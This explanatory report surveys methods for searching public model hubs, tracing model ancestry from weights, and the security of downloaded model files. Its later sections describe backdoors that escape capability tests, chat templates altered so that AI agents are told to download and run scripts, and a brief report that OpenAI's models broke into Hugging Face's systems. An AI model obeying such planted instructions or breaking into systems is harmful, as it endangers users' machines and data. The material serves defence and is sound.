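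Permutation symmetry also helps explain why merging works best between models with a common parent. The two networks above compute the same function, but averaging their weights gives (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), which computes a different one. The averaged network returns 8 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −2.

One solution is to build a network whose output doesn't depend on how the neurons in the model it examines are numbered. Such a network can treat the model as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them. Horwitz and colleagues call this approach elegant but computationally demanding. Each type of layer needs its own adaptation, and the methods still require too much computation for a hub with millions of models.

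Probing gets round the symmetry by ignoring the weights. The researcher runs the model f on a fixed list of inputs, or probes, and uses the answers as a description of the model:

φ(f) = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₘ))

For the tiny network, with probes 2 and −2, the description is (12, 10) before and after the swap. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found that even a simple version of probing worked surprisingly well, and they improved it by training a small generator to produce better probes. But probing still requires running every model on every probe.

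A researcher can also read the weights directly if the models being compared all come from one family. Fine-tuning changes weights slightly and leaves the neurons in the same order, so position 500 in a child corresponds to position 500 in its parent. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two groups of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier was trained on 25 classes drawn at random from 50. In one group, every classifier started from the same briefly trained parent, and in the other, each started from its own random weights. A simple program then predicted from the weights which classes each classifier had learned. It was right 84.4 percent of the time for the related classifiers and 50.2 percent for the unrelated ones, about what guessing would achieve.

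Adding training examples from three other families lowered the program's accuracy on the original family from 84.4 to 72.4 percent, although it had four times as many examples to learn from. The researchers therefore train a separate program for each family. This is practical because 20 families contained half of the roughly 250,000 models on the Hub with known origins. On versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, their method matched a model's weights to a text description of its training data with 89.8 percent accuracy. However, the families have to be known first, and Horwitz and colleagues counted only models with information about their pre-training.

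### Zoos built for research

A program that reads weights needs thousands of example networks whose properties are already known. Many uploads to public hubs lack documentation, so researchers have trained their own collections. In 2022, Konstantin Schürholt and colleagues released a dataset of 50,360 image classifiers, which they made by systematically varying the training settings. Another zoo, from 2025, is organised by training phase, which is a range of training settings within which networks behave alike. Behaviour can change sharply at a phase's boundary. Researchers can use this zoo to check whether a method that works in one phase also works in others.

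Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues added 14,000 models in five separate families. These collections make experiments possible, but their models are tidier than those on a public hub, where an upload may be mislabelled, broken or a copy of another model. In their atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues argue for datasets drawn from real repositories and assemble two from Hugging Face.

### Searching by response

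ProbeLog, the search method in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, can answer a query such as "dog" without any documentation. It probes models with pictures and uses their responses, although the paper's subtitle describes it as model search "from weights". It was designed for image classifiers, which have a separate output for each class.

The system shows every classifier the same 4,000 photographs from the COCO collection and records the value of each output for each photograph. An output that detects dogs will have high values for photographs with dogs in them, whatever its publisher called it. When a user types "dog", the system uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to score how well the word fits each photograph. It then puts CLIP's scores and the recorded values on the same scale and looks for outputs whose values resemble the scores.

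The comparison uses only the photographs that fit the query best. When Kahana and colleagues used all 4,000 photographs, the first result was correct for 16.9 percent of queries. Using only the best-fitting ones raised this to 43.8 percent. The researchers suggest this is because classifiers respond reliably to things they recognise and almost at random to everything else.

These figures come from 1,500 classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, covering 1,000 classes, so a random guess would be right 0.1 percent of the time. On 71 real models from Hugging Face, the first result was correct for 34.0 percent of queries, and at least one of the first five was correct for 53.7 percent.

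To reduce computation, the researchers ran each model on a random selection of the photographs and estimated the missing responses from patterns across models, much as a film site predicts ratings for films a viewer hasn't seen. With these estimates, using 4 percent of the photographs for each model worked as well as using 15 percent without them. The descriptions of all 1,500 models took up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 400 gigabytes for the models themselves.

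However, ProbeLog would be of little use to the hospital because COCO contains no medical images, so the responses would reveal little about which models recognise tuberculosis. The method would also need changes to work with language models, whose outputs are pieces of text that don't each stand for a concept such as "dog".

### Guessing from relatives

Related models often perform alike, so the Model Atlas can estimate performance with much less computation. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on about 17,500 models descended from Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. To estimate another model's score, they averaged the scores of its nearest relatives among those 300, measuring distance by the number of steps in the family graph.

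The estimates were off by an average of 3.2 points with one relative and 3.1 with five, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph. These are good results for a method that doesn't run any models. However, a language model extracted the known scores from model cards, so they may contain publishers' exaggerations and reading errors.

The same idea can fill in missing labels. Many models share a parent and have no children of their own, and Horwitz and colleagues gave each of these the most common label among its siblings. This raised the accuracy of licence guesses from 49 to 85 percent. A guessed licence is useful only for narrowing a search.

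An average would also give a mediocre estimate for a model that is far better than its siblings, even though that is the model a user would most like to find.

### Testing the neglected models

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, looked for such exceptions by running the models. They report that 0.0015 percent of the Hub's models account for 95 percent of downloads. Users may have found the best models, or they may have no way to recognise better ones. To find out, the researchers tested just over 2,000 descendants of four popular language models on questions about science, general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming.

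A "hidden gem" is a model outside the top 1 percent by downloads, inside the top 1 percent by performance, and better than every popular model in its family. All four families had gems for every task. The best popular version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights answered 83.2 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, while a rarely downloaded version answered 96.0 percent. Among the Mistral-7B models, the best popular version scored 40.6 percent in mathematics and the gem scored 80.7 percent. Each gem has the same number of weights as the popular model it beat, so it needs about the same computing power to run.

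The smallest gains, of just over 1 point, are less convincing. With about 500 questions per task, the score of a model that is right 90 percent of the time will typically vary by 1.3 points through luck, and the winner among several hundred models has probably been lucky. A gain of 12.8 points is too large to be luck, but it could have other causes, such as a model having seen the test questions during fine-tuning. The researchers also cut off mathematics answers at 512 tokens (pieces of text), which may have penalised models that write out long workings.

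More than 90 percent of the gems had no documentation of the performance that made them special, so a text search would not have found them. They also didn't cluster in any predictable part of the family graph, which limits how far a user can rely on related models to find them.

Testing every model in a large hub on all 2,500 questions would take too much computation. Kahana and colleagues adapted a method called sequential halving, which drops weak candidates early. In one version, every model answers the same 30 questions and only the best 100 advance. Those 100 answer 75 questions each, and the weaker half drop out. The questions per model then roughly double each round while the number of models halves, until one is left. Most uploads are poor or broken, so a few questions are enough to eliminate them. Using the same questions for every model prevents a weak model from beating a strong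 one because its questions were easier.

This takes an average of 50 questions per model, a fiftieth of the full test. Over 100 repetitions in each family, the chosen model's average rank was between 1.6 and 3.6. The best official versions, which most people download, ranked between 30th and 62nd. This is probably the most practical search method for the hospital, which could choose one family, write several hundred medical questions with known answers, and test a few hundred descendants. The hospital would not need anyone's training data or a program that reads weights. Kahana and colleagues say such programs are still limited to small networks and simple tests.

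### A capable model and a safe one

All of these methods look for ability. Sequential halving scores a model only on its correct answers, so a model that leaks private data or gives dangerous advice on some other subject would lose no points. A model with a backdoor, which is behaviour planted to appear only under a chosen condition, would also lose no points if that condition didn't come up in the test. ProbeLog has the same limitation, since it describes how a model responds to 4,000 ordinary photographs.

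Searching for the highest score may increase the risk, because it leads users away from models that millions of people have run and towards ones that hardly anyone has examined. Popularity is weak evidence of safety, but people have had more chances to notice faults in a widely used model. An attacker who knew which questions people used for searching could also fine-tune a harmful model to answer them well, so that the search would recommend it. Testing hundreds of obscure models also requires opening files uploaded by strangers.

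The hospital can establish that a model is capable by asking it a reasonable sample of the questions doctors will ask. To call it safe, the hospital would also need to know how it handles rare, badly worded or malicious questions, few of which appear in a sample of ordinary ones. For example, a score of 96 percent in mathematics doesn't show whether the model will double a child's dose when a nurse enters the weight in pounds.

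## Can a model's ancestry be established without trusting its label?

A user can often establish a model's ancestry without trusting its label if they have the weights of both the model and its suspected parent. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of a network trained from different random starting values. Researchers use this difference to rebuild family trees and to check claims that one model descends from another. A user who can't get the weights can compare the models' answers, but this is less reliable.

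### Why the parent matters

If the card for the volunteer's German model lists the wrong base model, the hospital will look up the wrong licence, training data and list of known faults.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that falsely matching a model to a parent may lead a company to take legal action or retrain a good model, while missing a real match leaves a faulty model in use.

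### Rebuilding a family tree from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes MoTHer, a three-step method that uses only the weights of unlabelled models to work out which came from which.

MoTHer starts by measuring the distance between each pair of models. For ordinary fine-tuning, it subtracts one model's weights from the other's, calculates the size of the difference in each layer, and averages over the layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree.

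Adapters need a different measure: the rank of the change, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix changes. A LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 16 can produce a change of rank 16 at most. Two siblings with separate adapters of this kind can differ from each other by a rank of up to 32, but each differs from the parent by at most 16, so rank separates parents from siblings. When the researchers used the ordinary distance on models with adapters of varying rank, accuracy fell from 100 to 78 percent.

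The distance from parent to child is the same as from child to parent, so MoTHer next has to find the direction of each change. It uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers. For weights w with mean μ, where E means "the average of", it is:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Ten weights made up of 3, −3 and eight zeros have a kurtosis of 5, while five weights of 1 and five of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a model learns general skills and falls almost steadily while it specialises. Their intuition, which they don't prove, is that general training needs a wider variety of weights. If two related models are both specialised, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

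The last step is to choose the tree with the lowest total weight. A link's weight is the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if its direction conflicts with the direction suggested by the kurtosis. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, so a strong distance signal can override a doubtful direction.

Suppose the collection holds the base model B, the medical model M, and a children's version C fine-tuned from M. The distances are 4 between B and M, 3 between M and C, and 6 between B and C. The average is 4.33, which makes the penalty 1.3. Kurtosis is highest for B and lowest for C. The chain from B to M to C totals 4 + 3 = 7. Making both M and C children of B totals 4 + 6 = 10, and reversing the chain so that it starts from C totals 3 + 4 + (2 × 1.3) = 9.6. MoTHer selects the first arrangement because it has the lowest total, and this matches the true ancestry.

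The researchers tested this on groups of 105 image models, each containing five trees with three generations. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right:

- Adapters of varying rank: 100 percent
- Adapters of one fixed rank: 96 percent
- Full fine-tuning: 94 percent
- A mixture of adapters and full fine-tuning: 83 percent in the paper's table, though its text gives 90

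Guessing would score about 5 percent. MoTHer scored 79 percent on a deeper tree of 121 models over five generations. On five versions of Stable Diffusion whose model cards describe their history, it got every link right except one, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of its sibling.

These results depended on the researchers telling the program how many separate trees there were and whether each model had come from general or specialised training. A user often knows the type of training, but hardly anyone knows how many trees a set of undocumented uploads contains. MoTHer also gives every model a single parent, so it would misplace the clinic's merged model, although a preliminary experiment suggested that a merged model's two parents can be found. In their later atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues add rules based on upload times and on typical patterns of quantisation and copying,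 which let them draw graphs in which a model can have several parents.

### Testing whether two models are independent

A user who wants to know whether one model descends from another can test that pair without reconstructing a whole family tree. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), presents statistical tests for this. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are independent, as they would be if training had started from separate random values. Two models count as independent under this definition even if they learned from the same data.

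The test relies on the permutation symmetry described earlier, which allows a network's hidden neurons to be reordered without changing what it computes. If two models are unrelated, so is the order of their neurons, and shuffling one model's neurons should make it neither more nor less similar to the other. If one model came from the other, their neurons are still in the same order, so shuffling makes the models less similar.

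The tiny network from the section on search had weights (2, −1, 3, 5), or (−1, 2, 5, 3) with its two neurons swapped. Suppose a fine-tuned child has weights (2.1, −0.9, 3.1, 4.9). Its distance is 0.2 from the original and about 5.0 from the swapped copy.

Two neurons have only two possible orders, so this match could easily be luck. A large network has far more, and Zhu and colleagues make 99 randomly shuffled copies of one model. They compare each copy with the other model and count how many match at least as well as the unshuffled version. The p-value is:

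p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) / (99 + 1)

If three copies match as well, p is 0.04. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible however closely the models are related. At that value, unrelated models would produce a match this good once in 100 tries. That may be enough for testing a single suspect, but a user who compared a model with 1,000 unrelated ones would get about ten false alarms.

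More shuffles would lower the limit but take more computation, so the researchers also use a quicker statistic. They pair each neuron in one model with the most similar neuron in the other and check whether the paired neurons hold the same positions. They then use a standard formula to turn the result into a p-value without shuffling, and combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on the 210 pairs formed by 21 language models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs got the smallest p-value the shuffling test allows, and with the quicker statistic their p-values were too small for the computer to store. Llama 2 and its predecessor, which are unrelated, got p-values of 0.98 with shuffling and 0.60 and 0.25 with two versions of the quicker statistic. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and compared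 them at four stages with four statistics. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2, but they can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. A hospital could use them to check a label that names a parent, but a positive result would be equally consistent with the two models only sharing an ancestor.

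### Comparing answers

Some companies offer a model only as an online service, so outsiders never see the weights. Nikolić and colleagues test such a model by sending it random prompts and recording the next token it outputs. They avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model completes the same way.

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so no fixed level of agreement proves descent. The test therefore includes control models, which have a similar purpose to the suspected parent but are known not to be ancestors. The suspected parent must agree with the model under test significantly more often than every control does.

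Suppose the suspected parent makes the same choice as the tested model for 420 of 1,000 prompts, and the closest of ten controls does so for 350. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise less than once in 1,000 tries. Ten comparisons create more opportunities for a chance result, so the method lowers its usual threshold of 0.05, to 0.005 at the strictest, which this result still passes.

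The researchers evaluated the test on two collections totaling over 600 models, each with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. The true parent gave the most similar answers in 93 percent of cases in one collection and 89 percent in the other. With more revealing prompts, the test needed only 500 to reach about the same accuracy.

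With more prompts, the test found more real parents but also more false ones, because it began to pick up small similarities that are real but unrelated to descent. For example, two medical models from different companies may give similar answers because they learned the same medical facts.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, 55 percent of the reported matches were correct in the collection of general models, and under 10 percent in the more varied one. The hospital should therefore include other medical models among its controls, because if all the controls were general models, any medical model would look like a relative.

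Simpler comparisons of outputs can fail. Zhu and colleagues measured how much pairs of models differed in their next-token probabilities. Code Llama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed from its parent more than a pair of unrelated models differed from each other.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to models with several relatives. The method searches the candidates for a significantly similar model, sets it aside, and repeats until none remain. The resulting list is meant to include every true relative at a chosen confidence level.

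### Fingerprints from inside the network

A fingerprint is a compact description of a model that should stay nearly the same after fine-tuning and differ between unrelated models. Some fingerprints are computed directly from the weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) do this with singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering a matrix's rows or columns doesn't change its singular values. *Who Built This Model?* also compares the directions themselves to distinguish closely related models.

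Other fingerprints come from representations, the lists of numbers that pass between layers while a model processes an input. The usual method, used in a system called REEF, feeds both models the same set of about 200 texts. It works out which texts have similar representations in each model and compares the two patterns. This works even if the two models' neurons are in different orders.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found two problems with this approach. First, the usual formula inflates scores when the representations have many more dimensions than there are texts. For two sets of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, it gave a similarity of 0.976 out of 1, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. Second, even the corrected formula gave seven unrelated language models an average similarity of 0.69. With their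 weights reset to random values, the same seven averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike.

Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which describes how a representation changes from layer to layer. If h is the representation entering a layer and h′ is the one leaving it, the size of the update is:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 7), the change has length 3 and the input has length 5, so ρ is 0.6. Reordering the neurons gives (4, 3) and (7, 3), and ρ is still 0.6. TrFP also records how ρ changes between neighbouring layers and how far the representation has moved from its starting point.

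The researchers compared six fingerprints on 56 models from seven families. PCS and ICS use weights, while REEF, CREF and AttnDiff use representations or related internal signals. For every method, a similarity of 0.5 or more counted as a match.

| Fingerprint | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | 100% | 0% |
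| CREF | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% |

The threshold partly explains REEF's very poor result. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.889 and unrelated pairs 0.728, so a higher threshold would have rejected many more unrelated pairs. Some errors would have remained, because in a smaller comparison one Qwen model scored as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own fine-tuned version.

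TrFP's inventors reported its perfect score, which covers 672 unrelated pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, a method with a true error rate of about 0.4 percent, or around four false alarms for every 1,000 unrelated models checked, could have made no errors on them.

### Where the methods fail

The methods fail in different circumstances, so a negative result from one may mean little. In the table, "reordered neurons" means that an owner has shuffled the neurons to hide the model's origin.

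| Method | Trained on another model's outputs | Heavy retraining | Reordered neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer's weight distance | Misses the other model | Probably less accurate | Fails |
| Shuffling test | Misses the other model | Works in tests so far | Fails |
| Comparison of answers | May match the other model | Can miss the parent | Works |
| REEF | Too many false matches to tell | Finds the parent, with false matches | Works |
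| TrFP | Unclear | Works in tests so far | Works |

Training on another model's outputs copies behaviour without copying weights. Zhu and colleagues define the resulting model as independent. This is reasonable for a test of weights, but a user may still want to know about such training, because the other model's terms of service may forbid it.

In July 2026, a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* identifies him as Michael Kratsios and reports that he cited US intelligence that Moonshot had relied on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. A Chinese spokesperson in Washington called the claim unsubstantiated, and Moonshot had not commented.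 Examining the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not settle the dispute. Anthropic doesn't publish Fable's weights for comparison, and even if it did, a model that had learned only from Fable's answers would pass a test of independence.

Heavy retraining moves a model's weights further from its parent's. Tang and colleagues found that two similarity scores, PCS and ICS, dropped clearly for some models with extensive further training. The PCS score also showed almost no similarity between Llama 2 and the same model after pruning (removing parts to make it smaller). The statistical tests of Zhu and colleagues work better on heavily retrained models. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, and its p-value was still too small to store. A similarity score can fall below a fixed threshold even when thousands of neurons still match far better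 than they would by chance.

An owner can hide a model's origin from the shuffling test by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues use a second test to address this. In many language models, two sets of weights feed each hidden neuron, and reordering the neurons has to move both sets together. The test matches neurons between the two models using one set, then again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings agree regardless of how the neurons are ordered.

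This second test has no mathematical guarantee, but it separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still detected the relationship when the researchers replaced individual layers of a Llama 2 descendant with new ones trained from scratch. Because the test can compare single layers, the researchers could also identify which Llama 3.1 layers Meta had kept in the smaller Llama 3.2.

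Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their output test only against owners who weren't trying to evade it, and they warn that deliberate changes to a model's answers could weaken it. TrFP assumes that the owner doesn't know which texts the examiner will use. Tang and colleagues report that TrFP withstood attempts to lower the similarity.

The accuser may also distort the evidence. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can exploit conventional fingerprints to make false claims of ownership. In a test based on models' answers, an accuser could choose controls that resemble the suspect as little as possible. An independent examiner should therefore choose the controls and the prompts.

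### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE language model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Its evidence was a fingerprint taken from the weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes the method, which calculates statistics for each layer's attention matrices and measures how closely two models' sequences of these statistics correlate. HonestAGI reported an unusually strong correlation between Pangu and Qwen.

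Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim within days. It said it had developed and trained the model itself rather than further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of its code drew on other open-source models and said it had credited them as their licences required.

Shared code doesn't explain similar weights, but a strong correlation doesn't prove that one model descends from another. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. If the statistics of most language models follow a similar curve from the first layer to the last, unrelated models will also correlate strongly. A high correlation is therefore convincing only when compared with the same measurement for many pairs known to be unrelated, including models as similar in design as Pangu and Qwen. The weights of both models are public, so outsiders can make that comparison.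 They can also look for matching neurons, which would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

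## What can go wrong when a downloaded model is opened?

A user has to download two models to compare their weights, and some model files run a program on the user's computer as soon as they are opened. The program may have nothing to do with the neural network. It could copy the passwords saved in a browser while the model loads and works normally.

Malicious code in a model's files is a separate danger from a bad model. A program in the folder of the hospital's new cardiology adapter could steal patient records before anyone asks the adapter a question, even if its weights are excellent. If the weights are at fault and the adapter recommends the wrong dose, patients are at risk only when someone acts on the answer. Security staff have long experience with malicious programs, which have to do something noticeable, such as contacting a server. Behaviour hidden in the weights leaves no such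 trace and needs different tests.

### How a model file can run code

Saving a trained network to a file so that it can be rebuilt later is called serialisation. Some file formats contain only data, such as the name and size of each matrix and the numbers in it. Others contain instructions for rebuilding the network, which the loading program carries out.

Files in pickle, a format built into the Python programming language, contain instructions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Python carries these out one at a time. Most do routine jobs, such as creating a list and putting numbers in it, but a few can import a function from elsewhere on the computer, call that function, or alter something already in memory. A normal model file uses these few to import and call the function that creates a matrix, then fill the matrix with weights. Python will also carry out the instructions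 in a malicious file, which can import and call the function that runs operating-system commands.

Pickle remains common because it can save almost any Python object and because PyTorch uses it. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that dated from July 2025 to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found that 929 repositories (9.3 percent) contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The most popular of these repositories came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

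A repository can also include the publisher's own loading code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, users must explicitly allow such code with the `trust_remote_code` option. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch Hub downloads a model's GitHub repository and runs its loading code without scanning it.

Even a file that looks like plain data can run code if the loading program turns the data into code. Files for Keras, another deep learning framework, describe each layer of a network in JSON, a plain-text format. The loading program reads a layer's name and fetches the Python object with that name. Earlier versions didn't properly check that the object was a layer, so a file could name a function that runs commands. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws of this general kind in Keras and in skops, a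 format for simpler statistical models that its developers describe as secure. The developers have since fixed all six. Google's security team told the researchers that loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code.

### Chat templates

A language model only continues text, so a chat program has to turn a conversation into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what. A chat template contains the rules for doing this. The template, which most users never see, can also add text of its own, such as a standing instruction to be polite.

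*GGUF* is a popular file format for running language models on ordinary computers. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that GGUF files can contain chat templates and system instructions as well as weights, so a user who downloads a file for its weights may also get a template. Anyone who can edit that template can insert instructions into every conversation without changing the weights.

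In normal use a template only produces text, so the harm depends on what happens to the text afterwards. A chat model with an altered template might suggest a dangerous command, which the user can ignore, but an AI agent with permission to run commands might carry it out.

### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format stores weights as plain data (names, sizes and numbers). It has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a safetensors file can't run a program the way a pickle file can. This protects only the weights file, and other files in the folder might still run a program.

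| Part of the download | Possible harm | Does safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights file | Loading the file runs a program | Yes |
| Custom loading code | The code itself is malicious | No |
| Chat template | Hidden instructions enter conversations | No |
| Scripts and installation advice | The user runs malware by hand | No |
| Values of the weights | The model behaves badly | No |

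Digregorio and colleagues argue that if a file format stores only weights, users just have to trust the code that builds the network instead of the file. That is worthwhile if the code comes from a widely used library, which many people examine, but pointless if it comes from the same stranger as the weights. Even a well-known library can be compromised. Attackers once altered the software for YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in pictures, so that it mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

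Safetensors also protects only people who use it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at 24 models fine-tuned from a text classifier with a reported pickle problem. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the others kept the parent's older format.

### Flagged models in other people's software

Security companies already scan public models and publish warnings. To find out whether developers act on these, Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database from the security company Protect AI listed as unsafe in January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also used Hugging Face's labels to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and searched the code of the web apps that Hugging Face hosts. They found the flagged models in several places:

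- Public code: 3,757 of the models (22.1 percent) appeared at least once, in 5,040 repositories.
- Derived models: 136 flagged models had a total of 419 fine-tuned children, which had 22,963 downloads between them.
- Software packages: 111 repositories that mentioned flagged models had produced 185 packages for others to install.
- Web apps: 1,239 apps mentioned at least one flagged model.

The researchers then studied how developers use these models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding files written for testing. For each file, a program drew a graph of how the model's name passes from one operation to the next. A second program looked for patterns that recur in many graphs and found 809, of which 195 remained after the researchers removed those contained in larger ones.

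In the simplest patterns, the model's name goes straight into a function that downloads or loads the model. In others, the name first passes through a variable or a function the developer wrote, or loading depends on a practical condition, such as whether the computer already has a copy. None of the patterns includes a check on who made the model or whether the file is the expected one.

This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but it can't show that nobody makes them. A search for frequent patterns will miss a precaution that only a few developers take, and a company may check models before they reach the code that loads them. The method also covers only public Python code.

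The 22.1 percent figure needs more caution because a model's name can appear in a file without anyone having loaded the model. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for testing software. In a narrower analysis, Nguyen and colleagues counted 553 places where code loaded a flagged model without an adequate safeguard and in a way that matched the model's reported weakness. In 261 of these, the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. Some of the omissions may be harmless because PyTorch has restricted pickle loading by default since version 2.6.

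The study's biggest weakness is that it depends on one company's database, and a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious. Of the 419 models derived from flagged ones, 100 came from YOLO11, more than from any other. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that three other scanners had flagged and judged it benign. The file calls a Python function that attackers also use, but only to fetch part of the network while rebuilding it. If Protect AI flagged YOLO11 for the same reason, almost a quarter of the derived models came from a model that was wrongly flagged. The database must also lack any malicious models that its scanner missed, so the true number of dangerous models in use could be higher or lower.

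### A fake OpenAI model at the top of the list

Most of the engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed took a model's popularity as a sign that other people trusted it. In May 2026, someone exploited that habit by uploading an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model from an account called Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the folder. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

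The repository became the top trending entry on Hugging Face and reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is therefore unknown and probably far below 244,000. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

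A larger campaign followed in November. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the security company JFrog found 3,501 fake app pages on Hugging Face that led visitors towards malware. The pages linked to GitHub repositories whose owners had given one another some 340,000 stars, or about 200 per repository.

Download counts are therefore poor evidence when they are only hours or days old. A count that has grown over two years would be harder to fake, especially alongside discussions and derived models from people with an established history. In the OpenAI case, the account name was a better clue than any number, and a user who followed a link from OpenAI's own website would not have reached Open-OSS. A scan of the weights alone would have missed the danger, because the harmful part was a script, and the model card contained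 instructions to run it.

### A safeguard that failed

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three serious flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. The flaws allowed a repository to run its own code even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off to refuse custom code. The security company Zafran published the details on 27 July 2026. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month.

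The library checked for custom code at one point in the loading process and loaded the code at another, so it could load code it had never checked. Hugging Face fixed this by moving the check to the step where the code loads. The fixed version came out on 1 May, almost three months before Zafran's publication, so people who update their software regularly had some protection before the flaws were widely known. But many people don't update regularly. Digregorio and colleagues found that some 2023 versions of Keras still had far more downloads than most newer ones with important security fixes.

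The name of a safeguard can also make people feel safer than they are. Keras has a setting called "safe mode", which older versions silently ignored when loading files in one older format. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading programs to 53 people with experience of sharing models. Their average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. Some added comfort was justified, because the setting does block some attacks, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough as a security boundary.

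In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anyone who downloads from a hub relies on the platform's security as well as on the publisher, which is one reason to want signed files.

### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

In November 2026, a researcher named Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, 黃 attributes the scan to a security group called Malspark. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later.

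Two of the five repositories offered "uncensored" chat models in GGUF format with a malicious program attached to the end of the model file. Software for running GGUF models ignores that part of the file, so the models worked normally. On 26 November the uploader changed the models' chat templates so that every answer began with a command that would start the malicious program if the user ran it. The other three repositories had templates with hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

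Reports of the scan differ on whether the first two models' original files were clean. 黃 says they were. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* gives upload dates of 14 and 16 November, and reports that the malicious program was there from the start but that nothing yet led users to run it. Either way, a user who inspected the template in the first week would have found nothing wrong.

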